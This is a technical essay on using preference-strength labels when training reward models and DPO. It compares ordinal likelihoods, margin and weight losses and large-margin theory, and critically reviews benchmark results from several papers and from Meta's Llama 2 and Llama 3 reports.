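Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, study all models of this form, including those with continuous scales. They prove that the loss is convex for every choice of f. If a penalty also discourages extreme scores, a more favourable answer always raises an item's estimated score, and on a bounded scale one stray answer has only a limited effect on the estimates. They developed the theory for Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare videos by how strongly the site should recommend them. In simulations, the estimated scores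 became more accurate as the number of grades rose, and Tournesol chose 21 grades. The simulated volunteers followed the model exactly, which real volunteers may not do.

Davidson's form also arises when annotators grade items separately instead of comparing them. In *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences*, Chen, Chakraborty and Bhadra (2026) suppose that each item independently receives one of two grades and that the item with the better grade wins. Wins and ties then follow Davidson's formula. The tie constant varies by pair and is large enough that two equally good items tie at least half the time.

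The cumulative and adjacent-categories models differ in how they treat answers that contradict a large gap. If the reward model scores A far above B, the cumulative model's pull is close to −1 whether the annotator said "B slightly better" or "B much better". In the adjacent-categories model, the two pulls are close to −3 and −5, so the more extreme answer still has a stronger effect.

### Why neither likelihood is a margin or a weight

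The usual margin and weighted losses are not equivalent to any of these models. If a loss is the negative log-probability of an answer, then e^(−loss), summed over all the answers, must equal 1 at every d. Each strength may have its own constant multiplier in this sum, since that only adds a constant to the loss and does not affect training. For a margin loss, e^(−loss) is σ(d − m) for an answer in favour of A and σ(−d − m) for the matching answer in favour of B. Their sum approaches 1 at a very large gap but is 2σ(−m) at d = 0, which is less than 1 for any positive margin, so the total cannot be constant. A weighted loss fails in the same way whenever some weight exceeds 1.

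The weighted loss resembles the adjacent-categories model at the first step. It equals w · log(e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2)) − w·d/2, so the weight multiplies d just as a signed score would. But the weight also multiplies the log term, which in the adjacent-categories model is the same for every answer. A weighted "slightly better" therefore keeps widening the gap, however large it already is, though more slowly than a "much better" does.

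### What the ten votes imply

Take the six votes for "A slightly better" and four for "B much better", and place the thresholds at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The cumulative model's average loss is

−0.6 · log[σ(1 − d) − σ(−d)] − 0.4 · log σ(−2 − d).

The best-fitting gap is d ≈ −0.72, in favour of B, whereas Bradley-Terry put it at 0.41 in favour of A. A little noise can turn a gap slightly below zero into an "A slightly better" vote, but it takes much more to turn a gap above zero into a "B much better". Any symmetric set of thresholds gives a best-fitting gap below zero for these votes. With thresholds at whole numbers, A would need eight mild votes to outweigh B's two strong ones.

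The adjacent-categories model also gives a negative gap, because the average score is 0.6 · 0.5 − 0.4 · 2.5 = −0.7 and, for any symmetric f, the best-fitting gap has the same sign as the average score. If all six answers are equally likely for equally good responses, the best-fitting gap is −0.25. This is not directly comparable with the cumulative model's −0.72, because d now measures the change in log-odds for each step of the scale. The two models predict similar choices, with 33% of annotators preferring A under the cumulative model and 32% under the adjacent-categories model.

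Six of the ten annotators answered "A slightly better" and four answered "B much better". At its best-fitting gap, −0.72, the cumulative model predicts only 18% and 22% for those two answers and puts most of the rest in between, where nobody voted. It cannot reproduce the split because one gap with one noise scale produces a single peak. The shift toward B is what a developer would want if the four annotators noticed a factual error that the other six missed, but if the annotators simply have different tastes, −0.72 describes none of them. A poor fit of this kind is useful information, though detecting it takes several votes per pair.

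### Two losses with learned thresholds

Annotators' thresholds are unknown, so Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) learn them together with the reward model in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. They use seven answers, the whole numbers from −3 to 3, which need six thresholds. The training program stores the logarithm of each distance between neighbouring thresholds, which keeps the distances positive and so keeps the thresholds in order.

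Their first loss is the negative log-likelihood of the cumulative model. Their second, the all-threshold loss, comes from work by Rennie and Srebro in 2005. It adds up one logistic loss per threshold: −log σ(d − t) for each threshold t below the annotator's answer, and −log σ(t − d) for each one above it. A gap that falls several categories away from the answer therefore incurs several penalties. (The printed formula places positive answers one interval too low, so that "slightly better" and zero share a target. If the code did the same, the results understate this loss.)

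Afsharrad and colleagues present the all-threshold loss as an alternative that assumes no probability model. For fixed thresholds, however, it is equivalent to the adjacent-categories model. Since −log σ(d − t) = log(1 + e^(d − t)) − (d − t), the whole loss can be rewritten as

(sum of log(1 + e^(d − t)) over all thresholds) − k·d + constant,

where k is the number of thresholds below the answer. The answer again enters linearly, through k·d. The first term is the logarithm of a polynomial in e^d with positive coefficients, which is exactly the form that the adjacent-categories model requires. It describes an annotator who decides separately at each threshold whether the gap exceeds it, with fresh noise each time, and reports how many thresholds the gap passed. On the ten votes, with the same five thresholds as before, this loss has its minimum at −0.83, not far from the cumulative model's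 −0.72.

A third candidate, the immediate-threshold loss, applies a penalty only at the two thresholds next to the answer. Afsharrad and colleagues left it out because Rennie and Srebro had found it inferior. However, the cumulative loss is just the immediate-threshold loss plus a term that depends only on the thresholds. If the thresholds are fixed, that term is constant and the two losses train a reward model identically. They differ only when the thresholds can move, because the extra term then keeps any category from shrinking to nothing.

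### Why the thresholds run away

Learning thresholds and rewards together creates a problem of scale. If the gap of every training pair already lies inside the correct interval, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by 2 keeps each gap in its interval but puts it twice as far from the boundaries. The noise in the model stays the same size, so each observed answer becomes more probable and the loss falls. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that in this situation the loss keeps falling toward zero as the multiplier grows, so no finite solution is best.

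They remedy this by adding λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. Keeping the thresholds small also keeps the rewards small, because the reward gaps have to fit between the thresholds. With λ = 0, the thresholds of a model trained on HelpSteer3 grew throughout training, the outer ones fastest. With λ = 1, they settled early. With λ = 0.1, they jumped suddenly between stable periods, and the rewards were unreliable during the jumps, so the researchers excluded checkpoints from the jumps. They found values between 0.1 and 5 workable, but the best one depends on the model and the dataset, so the method replaces hand-set margins with a single penalty weight that still has to be set by hand.

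They also compared symmetric thresholds, where the boundary for −2 mirrors the boundary for 2, with thresholds that can all move independently. They argue for independent thresholds on the grounds that annotators may be more cautious about strongly endorsing a response than about strongly condemning one. In a pairwise comparison, though, rating response 1 as much better also rates response 2 as much worse. Asymmetric thresholds can instead capture an effect of position. Wang and colleagues found a small one in HelpSteer2, where annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, although they could not rule out that stronger models had written more of the second responses.

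### Benchmark results

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, starting from fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B. They compared their losses against ones that use a margin, a weight or a soft label, with a preset value for each preference strength. They tested the reward models on two benchmarks that measure how often a model scores the better of two responses higher. RewardBench covers chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, while RM-Bench focuses on subtle errors and resistance to attractive style. The two datasets, three base models and two benchmarks give twelve comparisons. For each benchmark, the table averages accuracy over the six combinations of dataset and base model.

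| Loss | RM-Bench | RewardBench | Best of the six losses, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative, symmetric | 63.8% | 78.5% | 7 |
| Cumulative, asymmetric | 60.1% | 75.1% | 0 |
| All-threshold | 60.7% | 75.3% | 1 |
| Margin | 62.8% | 75.4% | 1 |
| Weight | 62.0% | 76.8% | 2 |
| Soft label | 59.9% | 73.8% | 1 |

The symmetric cumulative likelihood scores highest, beating the best alternative by one percentage point on RM-Bench and by just under two on RewardBench. The other two ordinal losses do no better than a margin or a weight. The asymmetric version includes the symmetric one as a special case but scores about three points lower on both benchmarks, so a sound statistical model of the labels can't fully explain the results. Three extra parameters are unlikely to make a large reward model overfit. Unstable training or chance seems a more likely cause of the gap.

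Chance could explain much of these results, because the researchers ran each configuration with only one random seed. Two of the three base models are closely related, since Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, yet the soft-label loss trained on HelpSteer2 scored 69.4% on RewardBench with one and 80.7% with the other. When scores vary that much, an average lead of one or two points is weak evidence. The main comparison also lacks a plain Bradley-Terry model, so it cannot show how much any of the six losses gains from strength labels.

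### Fewer errors and smaller ones

A separate test does include plain Bradley-Terry. Afsharrad and colleagues trained Llama reward models on HelpSteer2, counted the RewardBench pairs that each ranked incorrectly, and measured the size of each error by how much higher the model scored the wrong response. The plain model made 433 errors, averaging 3.83 in size, with the largest around 20. The symmetric cumulative model made 282, averaging 0.50, with none above about 2.5. The researchers conclude that the cumulative model errs only on ambiguous pairs and with low confidence, which would make it a safer guide for reinforcement learning.

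The drop in average error size, from 3.83 to 0.50, is probably due in large part to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all of a model's rewards by the same positive number changes the size of every error but none of the rankings. The ordinal model trains under a penalty that holds its rewards down. The plain model has no such penalty, so its gaps can keep growing for any pair it has learned to rank correctly. If its gaps were 7.6 times as large throughout, its errors would be too, and scale alone would explain the difference. A fair comparison would divide each model's errors by the size of its typical gap, which the researchers do not report. In their regularized runs on HelpSteer3, preferred responses in the evaluation data received rewards of about 0 to 2 and rejected ones about −1 to −2. On that scale, an error of 2.5 is as large as a typical correct gap, so it hardly indicates low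 confidence.

The scale of the rewards sometimes matters. If reward gaps are read as log-odds, a gap of 20 in the wrong direction means the model is nearly certain that the worse response is better, and a developer who uses the rewards without rescaling them will pass that overconfidence on. But dividing all the plain model's rewards by a constant, or penalizing large rewards during training, might correct the overconfidence without any strength labels.

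The fall from 433 to 282 errors is more informative because the number of errors does not depend on scale, but the 282 is hard to reconcile with the main results. *RM-R1* (2025) lists the sizes of RewardBench's four categories as 358, 456, 740 and 1,431 pairs. At those sizes, the ordinal model's accuracies in the main comparison imply about 220 errors in the three smaller categories, and roughly 400 or more once reasoning, the largest, is included. The 282 errors presumably come from another checkpoint or another way of counting, and the size of the improvement over plain Bradley-Terry remains uncertain.

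### Predicting the label itself

A model of graded answers can also be judged by how well it predicts those answers, which a benchmark of plain rankings does not test. Afsharrad and colleagues report in their main text that on HelpSteer3 the symmetric model predicts about 55% of held-out labels exactly and 85% to within one level. On the 448 held-out pairs of HelpSteer2, it predicted 29.7% exactly and 72.5% to within one level, with an average error of 1.06 levels. On the HelpSteer2 training pairs it reached 60.2% and 95.7%, which means that much of what it learned about strength did not carry over to new pairs.

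The 72.5% is less impressive than it sounds. According to Wang and colleagues, 22% of HelpSteer2 labels are zero and 33.3% are "slightly better" in one direction or the other. A program that always answered zero would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time. The trained model improves on exact accuracy by roughly 8 percentage points and on accuracy within one level by roughly 17.

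The zeros fit the cumulative model poorly. HelpSteer2's annotators could not declare a tie, and a zero arises when their scores disagree and the average rounds to zero, as when two people slightly prefer one response and a third slightly prefers the other. The model treats that zero as the answer of a single judge who perceived almost no difference. The other labels are also rounded averages, which are less noisy than the individual answers the model describes. A likelihood for each annotator's answer would match the theory better and keep the disagreement that averaging removes.

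Afsharrad and colleagues asked whether training with a simpler loss and adding thresholds afterwards would give the same predictions. They trained reward models with a margin, a weight and a soft label, then froze the models and fitted thresholds to their reward gaps.

| Method | Exact | Within one level | Average error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative, thresholds learned jointly | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |
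| Soft label, thresholds added later | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
| Margin, thresholds added later | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
| Weight, thresholds added later | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |

The researchers conclude that joint training is essential. But all three alternatives do worse than answering zero every time, which suggests a fault in the calibration. The added thresholds were fitted to the same pairs on which the reward models had trained for five epochs. Reward models tend to produce much larger gaps on pairs they have trained on than on new ones, so thresholds fitted to the training pairs will often put new pairs in the wrong grade. Fitting five or six numbers on a few hundred fresh pairs would take little effort and make a fairer test.

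### Training on corrupted labels

Graded labels can be slightly or badly wrong, and Afsharrad and colleagues tested two kinds of error on Llama with HelpSteer2. In one, they moved a share of the labels one level up or down at random. In the other, they replaced a share with levels drawn at random from the whole scale. Without added noise, the model's average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3%.

| Share of labels corrupted | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
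|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every label by one level did no visible harm. The researchers call this systematic noise and say the learned thresholds absorb it. However, a systematically biased annotator would err in one direction, for example by calling everything "much better", whereas these labels moved up or down with equal probability. A one-level move also never reverses a preference. At worst, it turns "slightly better" into zero, or zero into "slightly better". The test therefore shows that a reward model can rank responses well when the direction of its labels is mostly right but their strength is imprecise. This is reassuring about careless annotators but less so about the value of fine grades, because making the grades less precise did not measurably worsen the benchmark results.

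Random replacement lowers accuracy more. The researchers say that the model trained with 25% of labels replaced matches the clean model. This is true on RM-Bench (65.5% against 65.4%), but on RewardBench accuracy fell by almost four points. They did not train the margin, weighted or plain losses on the same corrupted labels, so the results do not show that the ordinal likelihood is unusually robust. The first column also gives a rough idea of how much accuracy varies by chance between runs. Accuracy was 80.8% with three quarters of the labels moved and 84.6% with all of them moved, a larger gap than most of those between losses in the main comparison.

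### The version for DPO

All these experiments concern separate reward models. In an appendix, Afsharrad and colleagues sketch the same two losses for DPO, with the gap in implicit rewards in place of the reward gap, and leave testing to future work. The algebra is the same, but the consequences differ because the gap in DPO describes how the language model itself behaves. Take β = 0.1 and thresholds at 0 and 1. A pair with the single label "slightly better" has its lowest loss at a gap of d = 0.5, which makes the preferred response about 150 times as likely relative to the rejected one as it was under the reference model. Under ordinary DPO, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. A label of zero would keep the ratio of the two probabilities the same as under the reference model.

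Runaway thresholds would also be a more serious problem in DPO than in a reward model. Doubling every reward in a reward model doesn't change its rankings, but doubling every implicit reward gap in DPO squares the factor by which training has changed the relative probability of two responses. In the example above, that factor would rise from 150 to about 22,000. The threshold penalty λ would then affect how far the language model moves from its reference, which DPO otherwise controls through β, and a developer would have to tune the two together.

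## What large-margin learning theory supports

A margin loss is not the likelihood of any graded answer, so researchers usually justify it with large-margin theory, which explains why classifiers do better on new examples when their training examples lie far from the decision boundary. For instance, *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal et al., 2025) cites this theory to motivate DPO margins that grow with preference strength. The theory gives good reasons to want a large margin, but most of it concerns a single margin shared by all examples.

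### Distance from the boundary

The last layer of a reward model is linear. It gives a response the reward v·h, where h is a list of features computed by the lower layers and v is a list of parameters. The reward gap on a pair is then d = v·g, where g is the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's. *Large Margin Rank Boundaries for Ordinal Regression* (Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer, 1999) used feature differences like g to turn ranking into classification. Each pair becomes one point g, which the classifier gets right when d is positive.

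The geometric margin of a pair is d/‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. It is the distance from g to the boundary where d = 0. Doubling v doubles every reward gap but leaves every geometric margin unchanged. The m in a margin loss is instead a fixed number on the scale of d.

A support vector machine (SVM) chooses the v that makes the smallest geometric margin as large as possible. Equivalently, it finds the shortest v for which every gap is at least 1. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove a guarantee for SVMs on data that a linear classifier can separate without error. After training on n examples, the expected error rate on a new one is at most the average, over random draws of n + 1 examples, of

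min(number of support vectors, D²/γ²) / (n + 1).

Here γ is the smallest geometric margin, D is the diameter of a ball that contains all the points, and the support vectors are the training points that determine the boundary. With n + 1 = 10,000, D = 2 and γ = 0.1, the bound is at most 4%. Doubling γ lowers that maximum to 1%. The number of features does not appear in the formula, which matters for language models because they have thousands of features. University of Oxford lecture notes prove further margin bounds that also omit the number of features.

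Strength labels do not appear in the formula either. Requiring a gap of 3 on every pair instead of 1 makes v three times as long and changes no ranking. Requiring different gaps on different pairs changes the solution, but it can only lower γ, because the SVM already maximizes γ.

Suppose a "slightly better" pair depends only on one feature and a "much better" pair only on another, so the two gaps are the two entries of v. Requiring a gap of 1 on both gives v = (1, 1) and a geometric margin of 0.71 for each. Requiring gaps of 1 and 3 gives v = (1, 3), with geometric margins of 0.32 and 0.95. The smallest margin falls by more than half, which makes D²/γ² five times as large.

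Unequal margins can still help if strong pairs differ more in their features. Dividing each g by its required gap m turns the unequal problem into an ordinary SVM problem with the same rankings, and the bound then applies to the rescaled points. If the points with large m were also the farthest out, rescaling reduces their spread and can tighten the bound. Whether it does depends on the model's features, so it can't be determined from the strength labels alone.

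### Theories that treat examples unequally

Herbrich and Weston (1999), in *Adaptive Margin Support Vector Machines for Classification*, gave each training example its own margin. They started from a bound on leave-one-out error, which is measured by leaving out each example in turn, training on the rest, and classifying the one left out. They proved bounds that explain the method's robustness to outliers. On standard datasets, its error was comparable to an ordinary SVM's. The method derives the margins from the arrangement of the data, not from anyone's judgment of how much an example matters. It therefore lends little support to margins based on preference strength, although Chittepu and colleagues cite it.

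Work on structured prediction comes closer. It deals with outputs such as the parse of a sentence, where some wrong answers are worse than others. Let c be the cost of ranking a wrong output above the right one, and write [u]₊ for u when u is positive and zero otherwise. Taskar, Guestrin and Koller's max-margin Markov networks (2003) demand a larger gap from costlier mistakes, an approach now known as margin rescaling. Tsochantaridis and colleagues proposed slack rescaling in 2004, which multiplies the penalty instead. For a single wrong output, the two losses are

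margin rescaling: [c − d]₊

slack rescaling: c · [1 − d]₊.

These are the margin and the weight from the list of five places, with a hinge in place of the logistic curve. Both losses are at least c whenever d is zero or negative, so the total loss is never less than the sum of c over the mistakes. This bound is the best theoretical reason to put strength into a loss. If a strength label measures how bad it would be to rank the pair wrongly, either loss is an upper bound on something the developer wants to reduce. The argument does not require the final reward gap to match the label.

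An upper limit can still have its minimum in the wrong place. Score the ten votes as before, with a cost of 1 for each "slightly better" and 3 for each "much better", so that B should come first by 12 to 6. The average slack-rescaled loss,

0.6 · [1 − d]₊ + 1.2 · [1 + d]₊,

has its minimum at d = −1, in favour of B. The average margin-rescaled loss,

0.6 · [1 − d]₊ + 0.4 · [3 + d]₊,

has its minimum at d = 1, in favour of A. Between −3 and 1, every vote pulls on the gap equally hard whatever its strength, so the six votes beat the four. Tsochantaridis and colleagues had a different objection, which is that margin rescaling can keep working on costly alternatives that the model already rejects comfortably. At c = 3 and d = 2, margin rescaling still gives a loss of 1, while slack rescaling gives zero.

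Cortes, Mohri and Rastogi's magnitude-preserving ranking (2007) trains the gap d to match the labelled difference s. One version penalizes (d − s)². Their generalization bounds rely on stability, meaning that replacing one training example changes the learned scores only slightly. With s = 1 for the mild votes and −3 for the strong ones, the best-fitting gap is the mean, −0.6. The theory assumes that s is a true magnitude, which is a stronger assumption than that s is an ordered grade.

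Rennie and Srebro's all-threshold loss (2005), which Afsharrad and colleagues applied to reward models, puts an upper bound on the number of grades by which a prediction is wrong. In its logistic form, each threshold that the gap falls on the wrong side of adds at least log 2 to the loss, so the loss divided by log 2 is never less than that number. This justifies using the loss to predict grades if every one-grade error is equally bad.

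### Which graded losses recover the right ranking

Limiting the penalty for mistakes is a weaker property than consistency. A loss is consistent if minimizing it with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model also minimizes the penalty for mistakes. In *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010) asked which losses are consistent when people compare several results for one query and each preference has a strength. The penalty for a ranking is the total strength of the preferences it contradicts.

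Duchi and colleagues' results are mostly negative. Finding the ranking with the lowest loss is NP-hard in general, so no convex loss that can be minimized efficiently is consistent for all data unless P = NP. They therefore turned to an easier "low-noise" case. This case requires that if people on balance prefer result 1 to result 2 and result 2 to result 3, their net preference for 1 over 3 is at least as large as the other two combined. They proved that even then no convex pairwise loss is consistent, whether strength enters as a weight or as a margin.

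The proof for margins uses three results and preferences of equal strength. Of the votes, 25% prefer 1 to 2, 1% prefer 2 to 3, 50% prefer 1 to 3, and 24% prefer 3 to 1. The best order is 1, 2, 3, which contradicts only the 24% that prefer 3 to 1. But under the plain logistic loss, the best-fitting rewards give result 3 a reward about 2.5 higher than result 2. Nobody prefers 2 to 1, so the reward of 2 falls far below that of 1, while the reward of 3 stays closer to that of 1 because 3 sometimes beats 1.

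This example makes the theorem less alarming. The wrong order contradicts 25% of the votes and the right order contradicts 24%, so the mistake is small. It also arises without any differences in strength, so plain Bradley-Terry has the same defect when the votes do not follow its model. And it needs at least three responses to one prompt, whereas many preference datasets contain only two. With two responses, a logistic loss weighted by the severity of each error is consistent, because the sign of the score gap favors the response with more total weight, but a margin can still fail, as it does in the ten-vote example.

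Duchi and colleagues also found a loss that is consistent in the low-noise case. It adds −a·d for each preference of strength a, plus a penalty that keeps the rewards from growing too large. With a squared penalty, a response's reward is proportional to the strength of the votes for it minus the strength of the votes against it. In the example, the net votes are 51, −24 and −27 percentage points, which puts the responses in the right order. The adjacent-categories likelihood for graded answers also depends linearly on the signed strength.

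In a test on 100,000 film ratings, the strength of a preference was the difference between a user's two ratings. The linear loss had an average test cost of 0.461 to 0.465 across five training sizes, with 15 runs at each, compared with 0.474 to 0.480 for weighted hinge and logistic losses. The advantage was small but appeared in nearly every run.

*The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2012) later strengthened both negative results and proposed combining many people's judgments of a query before fitting any scores. A developer with only one label per pair cannot use this method.

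### Margins and weights late in training

Consistency concerns unlimited data. A flexible model that trains for a long time on a limited dataset behaves differently, because it can eventually rank every training pair correctly. The gaps then grow large, and margins and weights become almost the same thing. Once d is well above m,

log(1 + e^(m − d)) ≈ e^m · e^(−d),

so an added margin acts like a weight of e^m. Margins of 1, 2 and 3 become weights of about 2.7, 7.4 and 20. The approximation is poor while d is still below m. At m = 3 and d = 1, the loss is 2.1, and the approximation gives 7.4.

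Weights lose their influence on the final ranking. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear classifier can separate the data, gradient descent on plain logistic loss makes the parameter vector v ever longer while turning it toward the direction that an SVM would choose. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) combines this result with margin bounds to explain why logistic regression generalizes well. A developer can therefore get a large geometric margin by training long enough, without adding a margin term m to the loss.

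Late in training, each pair pulls on v with a force close to e^(−d), where d is the pair's gap, so the pairs with the smallest gaps dominate. Multiplying a pair's loss by 3 affects this force as much as reducing its gap by ln 3, or about 1.1, and adding a margin of 3 is like reducing the gap by 3. These reductions stay fixed while the gaps grow without limit, so their effect on the direction of v shrinks to zero. If the loss uses d/3 in place of d, the force falls as e^(−d/3), and the pair's gap has to become three times as large as the others' to balance them.

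The two independent pairs from the SVM example show how slowly this happens. The slight pair uses a plain logistic loss, and the strong pair uses one of three modified losses. Both gaps start at zero, and time is the number of gradient steps multiplied by a small step size. The last three columns give the strong pair's gap as a multiple of the slight pair's.

| Time | Gap of the slight pair | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 | Gap divided by 3 in the loss |
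|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.09 | 2.42 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.15 | 1.53 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 1.65 | 1.24 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 1.33 | 1.12 | 2.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1.22 | 1.08 | 2.52 |
| Limit | ∞ | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Only the last loss leads to v = (1, 3), the solution of an SVM that requires unequal gaps. At first, this loss pushes the strong pair less than the slight one.

*Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini et al., 2021) proves the general result for linear classifiers on separable data. It gives each class a weight, an additive term and a multiplier on the score. As the parameters grow, the weight and the additive term stop affecting the solution, and only the multiplier still matters. The paper extends this result to groups of examples, which would cover strength labels if each grade were its own group. It also shows that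 the multiplier acts exactly like a weight when all scores are zero, which is why it initially pushes in the wrong direction.

### Evidence from neural networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the effect of importance weights fades in nonlinear networks. They trained image classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights clearly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of images classified as dogs no longer clearly depended on them. Models with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, about as often as models that differed only in their random starting point (78%). Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of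 the effect.

Several variations help explain the result. Flipping 5% of the labels made little difference, because the network could memorize the wrong labels too. Some of the weights' effect survived with an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, but not with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Removing examples had a lasting effect, unlike down-weighting them. By analogy, Meta's decision to train Llama 3 only on pairs from the top two strength levels may affect a long training run more than weighting those pairs would.

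Experiments by Kini and colleagues show that the linear theory is an imperfect guide to practical networks. On a ten-class image dataset whose largest class had 100 times as many training images as its smallest, weighting reached 72.6% accuracy, multipliers 79.6% and additive terms 80.8%. On a version in which half the classes were rare, additive terms reached 78.2% and multipliers 73.3%. The researchers tuned these settings on the test images, but the additive terms clearly still mattered. Multipliers did better in a bird-recognition task, where accuracy on the worst group after 300 epochs was 75.4% with multipliers, 70.1% with additive terms and 68.1% with the plain loss.

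### What carries over to short DPO runs

DPO runs usually last one to three epochs, which is far too short for the limiting results to apply. Byrd and Lipton's closest experiment fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but the models with the most extreme weights took more than 100 to settle. Soudry and colleagues' theorem also implies slow convergence. The distance from the SVM direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the distance requires squaring t. For example, halving the distance reached after 1,000 steps would mean training to 1,000,000 steps.

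DPO also starts with every gap at zero, at the top of the table, where margins and weights have large and different effects. At β = 0.1, reaching a gap of 5 requires the two responses' relative probability to change by a factor of e^50, and many pairs in a short run will not get that far. For those pairs, a margin of 3 still acts as a requirement for a larger gap, and treating it as a weight of 20 would greatly overstate its effect.

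The theory also assumes that the model can fit every label, which is impossible when the same pair carries opposite votes. In that case, changing the weights of the ten votes changes their best-fitting gap, however long training lasts. With one label per pair, a large model could in principle memorize every label, but one pass over the data gives it little opportunity. The optimizer matters too. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, changes the direction that training favours, although Byrd and Lipton saw the effect of weights fade with Adam as well.

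The effect of a margin or a weight therefore depends on run length. In the two-pair example, a weight of 3 makes the strong pair's gap 2.4 times the slight pair's at the start but only 1.2 times by time 100. A weight chosen for a one-epoch run may have much less effect in a longer one, and the ranking of two losses can reverse between an early checkpoint and a late one.

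## Using strength as a margin

Meta added a margin to the reward-model loss for Llama 2 and removed it for Llama 3. Between those releases, Amini and colleagues applied the same idea to DPO. Both versions use the loss −log σ(d − m), where d is the gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses (implicit rewards in DPO) and the margin m is larger for stronger preferences. The margin is meant to produce larger reward gaps for stronger preferences, but the reported gains are mostly modest, and some of them probably have other causes.

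### From Llama 2 to Llama 3

Meta wanted the reward model to score two responses further apart the more they differ. *Llama 2* compares a helpfulness reward model trained without a margin to two trained with one. The table shows the percentage of held-out pairs that each model ranked correctly, broken down by the annotator's rating.

| Margins, from strongest to weakest rating | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
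|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The margins helped most on the clearest pairs, where accuracy rose by 1.3 points with the small margins and 1.6 with the large ones. Meta considered these pairs the most important for the chat model. Over all pairs, the gain was about half a point. Tripling the margins added at most 0.3 points at any of the three stronger ratings and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points at the weakest. Differences this small could partly be chance, since Meta reports only one figure per setting. The comparison also lacks a model with the same margin on every pair, so it can't show whether the gain came from the strength labels or just from having a margin.

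The margins changed the scores as well as the rankings. Meta's histograms show rewards splitting into two clusters, more sharply with the larger margins. The researchers saw this as a reason to work on calibration, because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to the distribution of rewards. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses the margin under regularization, although regularization usually restrains a model and this margin pushed its scores apart.

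*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta dropped the margin because its benefit diminished as the data grew, but gives no figures. One possible reason is that a reward model trained on more pairs can better estimate gaps in quality from choices alone. Another is that Meta had already used most of the information in the strength labels by keeping only pairs from the top two levels. Under the large Llama 2 schedule, those pairs would have had margins of 3 and 2, so the margin would have done little to distinguish them.

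### DPO with an offset

Amini and colleagues call their method ODPO, for DPO with an offset. The loss on one pair is

−log σ(d − m), with m = α · f(score of preferred − score of rejected).

Here d is the gap in implicit rewards, f is an increasing function and α sets the size of the offset. With α = 0 the method is ordinary DPO. The scores can come from a classifier or from people who rate each response separately. Annotators could also state the difference directly.

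They derive the loss from a model of noisy rewards:

1. Add independent random noise to each response's implicit reward. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve often used to model maxima.
2. The difference between two such noises follows a logistic distribution. The noisy gap is therefore d plus logistic noise.
3. The probability that the noisy gap exceeds zero is σ(d), which is the Bradley-Terry model.
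4. The probability that it exceeds m is σ(d − m). Taking the negative logarithm gives the ODPO loss.

The main experiments used α = 1 and the natural logarithm for f. In the first, the researchers trained GPT2-Large to continue film reviews with positive sentiment, using a sentiment classifier to supply the scores. They varied β and recorded the average reward of the generated text and the KL divergence from the starting model. ODPO produced all the best trade-offs between reward and KL divergence with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and 66% of them with 7,500. At β = 0.5, the averages were as follows:

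| Pairs | KL, DPO | KL, ODPO | Reward, DPO | Reward, ODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 7,500 | 4.13 | 3.09 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 32.32 | 18.73 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The 90% confidence intervals for reward do not overlap at any of the three sizes, although those for KL do. In the second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, to give less toxic continuations of toxic prompts. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it by almost half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO did nearly as well as ODPO, and ODPO's share of the best trade-offs fell from 100% to 57%. Because DPO failed with 9,000 pairs and worked with 10,000, it was probably near the point where training starts to take effect, so a different learning rate or a longer run might have changed the comparison.

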